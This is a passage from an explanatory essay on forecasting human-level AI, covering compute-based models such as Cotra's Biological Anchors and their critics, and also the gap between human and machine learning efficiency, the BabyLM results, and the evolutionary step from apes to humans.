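So the brain's example, used this way, gives very little acceleration even in the chance of success. The ceiling is too far away. A closer one would make a large difference:

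| Most the search could cost | Yearly chance at 1e30 FLOP | Yearly chance at 1e33 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1e45 FLOP | 4% | 5% |
| 1e41 FLOP | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 1e35 FLOP | 12% | 30% |

The chance is also proportional to g. If developers doubled the number of orders of magnitude they covered each year, the chance would rise at once from 4 per cent to 8 per cent, a bigger increase than five years of approaching the ceiling would produce. But a forecaster who expects that is predicting faster growth in spending or chip production, which has nothing to do with the brain.

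This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal odds. Erdil offers it as a conservative way of handling ignorance, and it is a natural choice, but others are just as defensible. Someone who thinks that human researchers search far more cleverly than evolution would put most of the probability just above the amount of resources they have already used, which makes success in the next few years more likely. If those years pass without success, the remaining probability lies at much higher levels of resource use, and the yearly chance goes down.

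Counting all AI computation as search is also odd, since developers use much of it to train bigger versions of designs they already have. Even if just a hundredth of the computation counts, c drops only from 30 to 28 and the yearly chance from 4 to about 3.5 per cent.

Erdil bases his case for "abrupt accelerations" on AI's recent record. He reproduces a graph of how language models' results in mathematics changed once developers let the models compute for longer before answering, and he expects more surprises of that kind. This argument might well be right, but it doesn't depend on any facts about the brain.

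### Cotra's Biological Anchors

The most detailed forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. A biological anchor is an estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs, based on a quantity in biology. Cotra was forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as capable as a person. Her model estimates when someone will be able to afford to train it.

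Cotra began with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain, about 1e15 FLOP/s, and raised it to 1e16 because she judged that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than nature's. A neural network of that size would have about 1e15 weights, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had built by then. To estimate the computation needed to train it, she used the relation researchers had observed between a network's size and the amount of training it needs.

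The amount of training computation depends on the horizon, Cotra's term for how long a system has to act before it finds out how well it did. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, but the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, each requiring a thousand times more computation than the one before. She also used three anchors that avoid this calculation or change its starting point.

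| Anchor | Source of the number | Training FLOP, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 1e30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, feedback within hours | 1e33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, feedback within years | 1e36 | 15% |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while a person grows up | 1e24 | 5% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals since neurons appeared | 1e41 | 10% |
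| Genome | A network with one weight for each of the genome's 750 million bytes | 1e33 | 10% |

Cotra weighted the six anchors by how plausible she judged each to be, and assigned a tenth of the probability to none of them. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent. Alexander explains that it was hard to believe because 1e24 FLOP was only slightly more than the training of GPT-3 had taken. If that were enough, developers would have stumbled on human-level AI while building the next model. Cotra's three network anchors are between six and twelve orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor because they assume the learning methods of 2020. The gap is in effect her estimate of how much more computation is needed without a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

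The rest of the model is about money. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, so a training run of 1e33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years from then on.

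A simplified calculation shows how these assumptions produce a date. Between 2020 and 2040, the price of computation halves every two and a half years, or eight times. If the amount of computation required halves at the same rate, the total cost falls by a factor of 256 times 256, or about 65,000, from $10 quadrillion to roughly $150 billion. By then, the largest budget has doubled every two years for fifteen years, rising from $1 billion to about $180 billion. So on the medium-horizon anchor, the training run becomes affordable in about 2040.

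Cotra's full model gives each anchor a wide uncertainty range and limits spending to a share of the economy. Her overall estimate was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Those three figures imply that the chance of success averages about 1 per cent a year up to 2031. From 2031 to 2052 it is nearly 3 per cent a year, if success has not already come, and after that it falls to about 2 per cent. The chance rises while affordable computation passes through the range of the most likely anchors, and then declines. In the model, progress itself does not speed up and, if anything, slows, because spending grows more slowly after 2025.

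### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He compared it to predicting that human-level AI will become possible when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. That prediction is obviously silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation differently, and that we miss the absurdity only because we don't know how a brain uses it or how a future AI would.

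Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Victorian notes that the Moon travels through space and believes it is about 350 kilometres across (it is actually about ten times wider). The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, and ships double in length about every eighteen years, so he concludes that ships will be as large as the Moon, and able to travel through space, in 2052. His arithmetic is correct, but ships were not kept out of space by their size.

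Karnofsky replied to the energy comparison by arguing that computation is a justified yardstick because AI performance had improved systematically with more of it, and because machines had started to succeed at vision and speech around the time their computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If all of that had been true of watts, and there had been no better candidate, he would have wanted a forecast based on watts too. So the case for counting FLOP rests on a correlation in AI's record as well as on the analogy with the brain. This is a good reply, but it also makes the method more dependent on extrapolation than it first appears.

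Yudkowsky's second objection was that AI advances through new approaches that no smooth rate of algorithmic progress can represent. If better algorithms merely halve the required computation every two or three years, he said, researchers should be able to match GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and only about twice the computation. They should also be able to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He thought both claims were plainly false.

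Paul Christiano offered some evidence from chess on how much hardware and software each contribute to progress. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer world championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have cut the computing expense of winning that championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware mattered more for that goal. But the comparison changes if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old software cannot reach that level with any realistic amount of hardware. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on whether they use an old, easy goal or a new, hard one.

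Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, argued that algorithms mostly follow hardware, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and discover methods that would have been useless on weaker machines. A forecast of acceleration depends on this link. If good algorithms reliably appear soon after the hardware for them does, AI should match the brain's ability fairly soon after matching its computation. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that software might unpredictably change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Erdil's assessment counts against the stronger versions of Shulman's view, since he still judged developers' algorithms worse than the brain's in many domains about two years after they passed 1e24 FLOP.

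Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the anchors, which was to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI comes sooner, and the estimate still holds as a rough upper limit on the date. Her report made a similar point, but she ultimately treated the result as a central estimate because data, testing or regulation might also cause delays.

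Yudkowsky responded that even a loose upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive approach would work. He suspected that scaling up the exact design of the GPT models would stop yielding improvements not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, along with decades of further invention, would probably be enough. This was their main disagreement, and it concerns neural networks more than brains.

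They also disagreed about whether such forecasts would be too early or too late. Moravec's forecast had been too early, which might suggest adding time. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's to be too late. He thought the right anchor for training lay between evolution, a blind process, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience. He expected new methods to move AI from the first towards the second, so it would need less computation than she had assumed. He gave no probability distribution, but said that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

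He added a jibe about "Platt's law", the half-serious rule that every forecast puts powerful AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was thirty-two years away, Vinge's forecast thirty and Moravec's 1988 forecast twenty-two, so the pattern is only rough. The pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer looks respectable, but it cannot show that any particular forecaster did.

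### How Cotra's forecast has fared

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible and asked which part of the model had failed. He took figures from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson.

Crox found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Developers used 3.6 times as much computation each year, and better algorithms made each operation worth about 3.0 times as much. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices but did not account for developers running training for longer. Their main mistake was to estimate algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, when it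 was closer to 200 per cent.

Alexander describes the gap that growth has to close in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year (0.56 orders of magnitude) and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year (1.03 orders). Correcting only algorithmic progress, and keeping Cotra and Davidson's other inputs, gives about 13 years, so that one error accounts for almost all of the ten-year difference.

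Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because image recognition was a narrow task that many researchers could work on directly. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead. Matching AlexNet had become an easy goal with few improvements left to find, and progress on hard goals at the frontier was faster. Christiano's chess comparison had shown the same pattern.

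Tests of the model's sensitivity had failed to expose the problem. When Alexander experimented with it in 2022, he replaced Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the faster one from Hernandez and Brown. But he also assumed that the price of computation would fall more slowly, cut the share of the economy that anyone would spend, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much, when in fact they had partly cancelled out. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research saw the weakness more clearly, arguing that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for quantities like algorithmic progress. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had also criticised the algorithmic estimate as flimsy, although his main complaint was that the model depended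 on Moore's law continuing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such models fragile because modest changes to the inputs can move the predicted date by decades. It also describes an alternative, Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which estimates the required computation from how neural networks improve with scale and uses no biological quantity.

With Epoch's numbers in place of the original ones, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting two inputs brings an old model into line with current opinion. His praise is premature, because nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. Agreement with current opinion is also a weak test, since many people in the field have read the same data on computation and algorithms. So far, Cotra has been right that growth in effective compute was the thing to measure, but wrong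 about how fast it would grow. Only the lowest of her anchors has been tested.

If algorithms have improved threefold each year since 2020, the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 was roughly equivalent to 1e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is about one order of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor and four below the medium-horizon one. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, developers would pass the first about a year later and the second around 2029. If they pass 1e33 without reaching human-level AI, the short- and medium-horizon anchors, which hold half of Cotra's weighted probability, will have proved too low. The share is larger if the lifetime and genome anchors are included.

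A critical reply to Alexander's retrospective argues that he was too lenient on the model. Rough estimates built from several guesses work when each guess is fairly good. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer that is off by a factor of about five. But the method fails if one guess has no connection to what it is meant to measure. The evolution anchor consists mostly of computation in the nervous systems of tiny worms, and it is hard to see how that bears on how much computation engineers need. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the result. The critic replies that if a method produces one meaningless number, that is a reason to distrust its others. The criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, but it is much weaker against the network anchors, which came from measurements of how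 real networks learn.

The reply also claims that the new approach Yudkowsky expected did arrive. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold. AI still improved quickly because models had begun to do more computation before answering. Alexander had noted the same development but judged it too small to count as a new paradigm. A defender of Cotra answered that it added perhaps two years of progress at little cost, and that doing much more computation per answer soon costs more than hiring a person. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but so far not about the reason. Most of the error came from faster progress of the ordinary kind, which her model already included.

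That progress was faster than Cotra had forecast, but it had not necessarily accelerated. If frontier algorithms were already improving threefold a year in 2020, the forecast could move a decade earlier without any change in the pace of AI progress. Davidson's version does include acceleration. He added the possibility that AI systems would help develop their successors, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He didn't change the estimates of what a brain needs, so the ten-year shift came from his assumption about automating research.

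## The gap between human and machine learning efficiency

Cotra's network anchors are six to twelve orders of magnitude above her lifetime anchor, and some researchers see that gap as an opportunity. They argue that people are far more sample efficient than machines, meaning that people learn far more from the same amount of data or experience. They conclude that a much better way of learning must exist, and that finding it would move AI forward by years in one step.

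### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company looking for a new technical approach to AI. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.

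Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He thinks this could help explain why a model that does well on hard tests can also introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

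Part of the difference may lie in how learners judge their own progress. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands of steps to reach an answer and learns nothing until a program grades the answer. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way, as when a chess player loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. People seem to have a very reliable value function. Teenagers learning to drive notice immediately how badly they are doing, and they can drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever expects value functions to make training faster, but he considers poor generalisation the more basic problem. He says he has opinions about how to solve it that he can't discuss publicly.

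He called the human ability "a proof that it can be done", but cautioned that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the ability harder to reproduce.

Sutskever expects present methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. It would start out like an eager fifteen-year-old and learn jobs by doing them. Patel suggests that if many copies learned different jobs and a company merged what they had learned, the result could do every job in the economy. Sutskever thinks very rapid economic growth is possible but hard to predict. His forecast is therefore a slowdown followed by a breakthrough, which could leave AI ahead of its past trend or behind it, depending on how long the slowdown lasts.

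### A brain-like algorithm on a gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects much more sudden progress. ("Foom" is slang for a leap from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability.) He describes the brain's cortex as 100 million repeating units with about six layers each. He sees it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and as the main source of human intelligence. With the same brain design, people have learned to farm, do science and run companies. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone setting up a research project first. Since no one knows how the cortex works, he concludes that there is a very powerful learning algorithm that no one has yet discovered.

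Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever get there. They get most of their ability from imitating human writing, which he says quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge and then stops helping. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that took very little more.

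His estimates are extreme. He guesses that training such a system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, and a thousand times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to AI that far exceeds people in essentially every field would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in the scenario AI 2027. He expects the transition to last two years at most, and possibly no time if a single training run covers the whole distance. He thinks all this is "probably 5–25 years" away, but without much confidence.

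The hardware estimate comes from Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and synapses and takes 1e14 FLOP/s as an upper bound. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate and close to the 8.3e13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Byrnes also argues that a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, despite its 100 trillion synapses. A commenter objected that spikes are sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. The accuracy of the hardware estimate matters most for who could build such a system. If Byrnes is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a hobbyist couldn't afford the hardware but a large company easily could.

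The suddenness also depends on the claim that going from a promising version to a superhuman one would involve no slow step. The opposing view, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that developers can use the advantages of machines before the algorithm reaches human level. They could make an early version bigger and faster and run many copies, so even a mediocre algorithm would be useful, and people would have warning of a superhuman one. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove but doesn't stop early versions from being impressive, and that he can't think of one. His not being able to think of one is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for an algorithm nobody has seen.

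His premise about the cortex is also open to doubt, because the cortex may do roughly what artificial networks do, and the important differences may be elsewhere in the brain. Still, his version of the argument ties acceleration to the brain more directly than most. He expects the process he describes to be very fast even without AI systems that improve themselves, though such systems would shorten it.

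### A child's words and a model's words

The usual measure of the gap is a word count. The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest in training language models on human-sized amounts of text, limits each model to 100 million words. Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, even ten trillion tokens come to 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the BabyLM limit.

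This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages. As Sutskever told Patel, a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) describes a contest to train language models on limited text. The Strict track had a limit of 100 million words, and the Strict-Small track had a limit of 10 million. Entrants could repeat the text up to a total of 1 billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller, which usually means ten passes. Two other tracks added captioned images or feedback from a larger model, so that the learner, like a child, had more than text to learn from.

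One test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GLUE, another set of tests, includes tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average scores across the language tasks for 2025. The organisers trained the baseline models themselves, mostly using methods that had won in earlier years.

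| Track | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small (10 million words) | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction with a larger model | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Text and images | 49.0 | 55.8 |

GPT-BERT, the winning method of 2024, was the best baseline in both text-only tracks. It scored 57.3 with 10 million words and 63.0 with 100 million, so ten times as much text raised its score by 5.7 points.

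The gap is much wider for some abilities than for others. On the grammar test BLiMP, Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, every entry fell short of people. A separate study of what speakers imply found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children. The contest models also failed to learn new tasks reliably from a few examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that networks develop the mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Existing methods can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but much less of other abilities.

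Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept the same word limits for the fourth challenge and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The challenge's workshop is due at the end of October 2026, but some entrants have already published scores. With 100 million words, the model in *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) got 76.62 per cent on BLiMP, within the GPT-BERT baselines' range of 74.56 to 79.29. With 10 million words, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) got 71.19 per cent, close to a GPT-BERT baseline's 71.66, with fewer than half as many weights. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a model trained only on French, gives 80.75 per cent as the best English score posted at the time. Teams train and score their models in different ways, so small differences mean little, but on this evidence two years of competition have not produced a large improvement.

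This isn't strong evidence that no jump is available. The 2025 challenge received only 12 papers, mostly from university groups with modest budgets, and its models used very little computation. The larger GPT-BERT baseline has about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens in training. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 1.2e18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the 1e24 FLOP that Erdil estimates for a human upbringing. BabyLM therefore doesn't show how much a machine could learn from as many words as a child gets if it also had as much computation as a child.

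### How many years of progress the gap is worth

Computation gives another measure of the gap, and one that is easier to turn into years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation labels a rough note, makes the estimate as follows:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes 1e24 FLOP.
2. A future model, two generations after GPT-4, will take 1e29 FLOP to train.
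3. If each operation the future model performs is as useful as one in a brain, its training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's.
4. The brain is not the limit of what is possible, and better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders.
5. The total room for improvement is therefore 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

The gap of five orders of magnitude in step 3 depends on a model that was hypothetical when Forethought wrote. Using the 5e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4, the ratio to a human lifetime is 500, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. This replaces a guess about training with a published estimate, but it requires a stronger assumption about usefulness, that Grok 4 is as capable as a person for its size. If it isn't, the real gap is larger than 2.7 orders of magnitude.

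*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the same rate of algorithmic progress in training as Crox, a factor of about 3 a year. It also cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after the main training add another factor of 3, for a combined factor of 9 a year. The table below uses 3 and an intermediate rate of 6, which are gains of 0.48 and 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the gap by the yearly gain gives the number of years needed to close it.

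| Gap | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3x | Years at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 to human efficiency | 2.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 1e29 FLOP model to human efficiency | 5 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Beyond human efficiency, low estimate | 4 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Beyond human efficiency, high estimate | 10 | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Forethought's midpoint for the whole distance | 12 | 25.2 | 15.4 |

If developers close the gap at these rates, progress won't speed up, because the rates are the existing trend. If one discovery closes it, AI would make a discontinuous jump equal to 5.7 years of algorithmic progress on the smaller estimate, or 10.5 years on the larger, assuming efficiency otherwise triples each year. The gap is the same size in both cases, so forecasters can't use its size to predict which will happen.

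The discovery is also less valuable the later it comes. Suppose the gap is 2.7 orders of magnitude and the discovery comes in five years, at the early end of Sutskever's range. Steady threefold improvement each year would by then have closed 2.4 of those orders, and the discovery would be worth about eight months of progress. If the gap were five orders, it would still be worth about five and a half years.

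This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that ordinary progress closes the same gap that the discovery would. A method that halves the computation needed to process a text doesn't help the model learn more from each word. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argued that algorithmic improvements in language models, to the extent they are real, come from these models' particular reliance on data and computation. If he is right, developers could keep improving their algorithms by a factor of 3 each year without getting much closer to models that learn like a person. The discovery would then keep its full value however long it took to find.

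The estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the human level is much more speculative. Forethought takes it from work by Davidson and Houlden, and the two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million. There could be this much room for improvement because people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, some people learn much better than others, and evolution searched blindly within biological constraints.

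Forethought also claims that the brain is "severely undertrained". A fixed amount of training computation produces the best network when the network's size and amount of data are balanced. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses and about a billion seconds to train them, which is 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller brain trained for much longer would perform better for the same amount of computation. Animals can't train for that long because they have to grow up and reproduce.

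But large networks generally learn more from each example than small ones do, so the brain's excess synapses may be one reason people need so few examples. A machine without them would save computation but need more data. Developers might also get some of the human advantage just by building larger networks, without discovering anything new. The claim that brains are undertrained is reasonable, but it slightly weakens the case for an undiscovered algorithm.

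### What evolution may have taught in advance

Perhaps people only seem to learn quickly because evolution has already given them much of what they would otherwise have to learn. Sutskever raised this possibility himself in the interview with Patel. He thinks it explains vision, hearing and movement well, since these mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. He said that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, although small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety. The teenager's ten hours of driving practice build on these abilities.

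He doesn't think evolution explains how people learn mathematics or programming. Both are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably. This suggests to him that people have "just better machine learning, period".

The argument works well against the idea that evolution stored particular skills, which the small size of the genome also makes doubtful. It is less convincing against the idea that evolution supplied more general abilities, because a mathematician may be using much older abilities to picture space, follow rules and plan ahead. Sutskever also listed language, though with less emphasis than mathematics and programming, and language is a difficult case for him. Byrnes uses Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without any grammatical language to copy, to show that brains do more than imitate. But children might also create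 such a language if they are born with a disposition towards grammar.

Emotions may be among the innate traits that help humans learn efficiently. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever suspects that emotions adjust the human value function in ways that evolution fixed in advance.

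Developers may still find a more efficient method. A useful disposition that fits in the genome is part of that method, whether one calls it learning or inheritance, so copying only the brain's general learning rule might not be enough.

### What the senses add

Children also take in much more than words. If each of the million or so fibres from one eye carries ten bits a second, a person who has been awake for about 670 million seconds has received over 800 terabytes through that eye. A model's ten trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, fill 40 terabytes. Measured this way, the person gets about twenty times as much data as the model.

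Most of those bits are repetitive, since a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next, and hardly any concern algebra. Children born blind also learn to talk. The calculation therefore shows mainly that raw counts of data, including the 75,000-fold gap in words, are poor measures of how efficiently anyone learns.

BabyLM offers some direct evidence, because entrants could train on images as well as text. Choshen and colleagues report that no submission to the image track beat the baselines, and they merged it into the other tracks for 2026. But the track received only one entry in 2025, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made image data they supplied may have limited what entrants could do. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects and seeing what happens. Rich experience could still explain much of what small children know about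 the physical world, but it does less to explain how an adult learns a new programming language from one short book.

### Whether scale can replace efficiency

Developers may not need models that learn as efficiently as people. Patel pointed out that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, though he and Sutskever agree that people are still better at *learning* them. Every person has to start from scratch, whereas a company can train one model and copy it. If the computation used to train Grok 4 is divided among 500 copies, each copy's share is no more than Erdil's estimate of the computation in one human upbringing.

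More data can make up for inefficient learning only where there is enough to learn from. The supply of human text is finite, as Sutskever noted, and reinforcement learning yields relatively little information from each long attempt. If a project takes a month and the only feedback is whether it succeeded, the model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once if the project is a piece of software, but not if it involves running a real factory or waiting for cells to grow. Sample efficiency is therefore most valuable where experience is slow or expensive to get.

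If scale is enough for AI to do most work, AI can reach human level on the present trend, and an efficient learning method will come as a later improvement. If scale isn't enough, progress should slow down until someone finds that method. Progress would rise above the present trend on the way to human-level AI only if someone found the method fairly soon, while the present approach was still working.

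### When someone will find it

Byrnes considers the objection that if a much better method existed, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize, though its proof may turn out to be elegant. These are fair examples of how people can miss simple ideas for a long time. For the same reason, they don't help predict when a breakthrough will come. Someone who knew in 1950 that suitcases would one day have wheels could not have worked out when.

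Sutskever offers a reason to think the search has become easier. He told Patel that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too weak to demonstrate them. AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper whose experiments each used at most 64. Laboratories now have far more chips, so he thinks computing power is no longer the main obstacle to testing a new idea. He says ideas are scarcer than computing power because the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, and there are now "more companies than ideas". A faster search is plausible, and would fit Shulman's view that progress in algorithms mostly follows progress in hardware, but it would come from cheap computers, not from the brain's example.

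He also expects that when one company finds the method, its rivals will know that "something different is possible, and that is information", even though they won't see how it works. The rivals already know that brains learn efficiently, but the brain leaves open questions such as whether ordinary chips can run the method at a reasonable cost and whether human researchers can find it. A working machine would show that both are possible, and a rush of imitators would probably follow.

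## The short evolutionary step from apes to humans

Another argument for a jump in AI progress compares humans with apes. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and have similar brains, but they fish for termites with sticks, while humans have gone to the Moon. If evolution got from ape-level to human-level intelligence with a few modest changes, AI about as capable as an ape might also be a few modest changes away from human level. Good reasoned along these lines in 1962 when he expected the step from a lizard-like machine to a human-like one to be fairly easy.

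### What changed in the brain

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago. Animals have had brains for roughly 600 million years, so everything that distinguishes us from chimpanzees evolved in about the last 1 per cent of that time.

For most of those years, our ancestors' brains hardly grew. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres. *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking relative that died out around two million years ago, had about 450. *Homo erectus* later reached about 900, and the modern human average is around 1,350. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons and a person about 86 billion, which Carlsmith rounded up to 100 billion.

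The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain's 86 billion neurons are roughly the number one would expect in a primate brain of its size. In rodents, by contrast, larger brains have larger neurons, so she calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain is therefore a scaled-up primate brain in its number of cells, not a new type of organ.

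However, neuron counts don't show what the neurons compute. Two brains with the same number of neurons could run very different algorithms, just as two computers with identical chips can run very different programs. As far as the biology shows, human abilities could come from more of the same brain tissue, from better algorithms, or from both.

### Yudkowsky's case for better algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) attributes the difference between ape and human intelligence mainly to the brain's algorithms. He argues that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, it would not have taken millions of years. This argument is plausible but not conclusive. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, which may be why brains grew slowly.

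Yudkowsky also makes a more careful argument about the benefit of more thinking. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour saving the energy and the brain should shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable, and that larger brains may have made further improvements to the algorithms more valuable too.

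If AI works the same way, a company that finds a better algorithm will also get more out of every chip it already owns. The fossil record doesn't show how large this effect would be, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. It does count against the idea that each equal step in intelligence requires ten or a hundred times more hardware, because the whole step from ape to human took a brain three or four times larger.

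Brain size accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in measured intelligence among people (a correlation of about 0.3), and even that may partly reflect childhood nutrition. The mathematician John von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average scientist, though his brain was not twice as large.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument about Albert Einstein, whose brain was much like any other physicist's but who made several major discoveries in 1905 alone. The essay concludes that small changes to an AI system near that level could have equally dramatic effects. One commenter objected that Einstein was ahead of everyone else by definition, and that whoever is slightly ahead gets to the undiscovered physics first. On this view, the gap in achievements greatly exaggerates the gap in ability, and can be large even where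 ability rises smoothly.

### Whether intelligence is one simple algorithm

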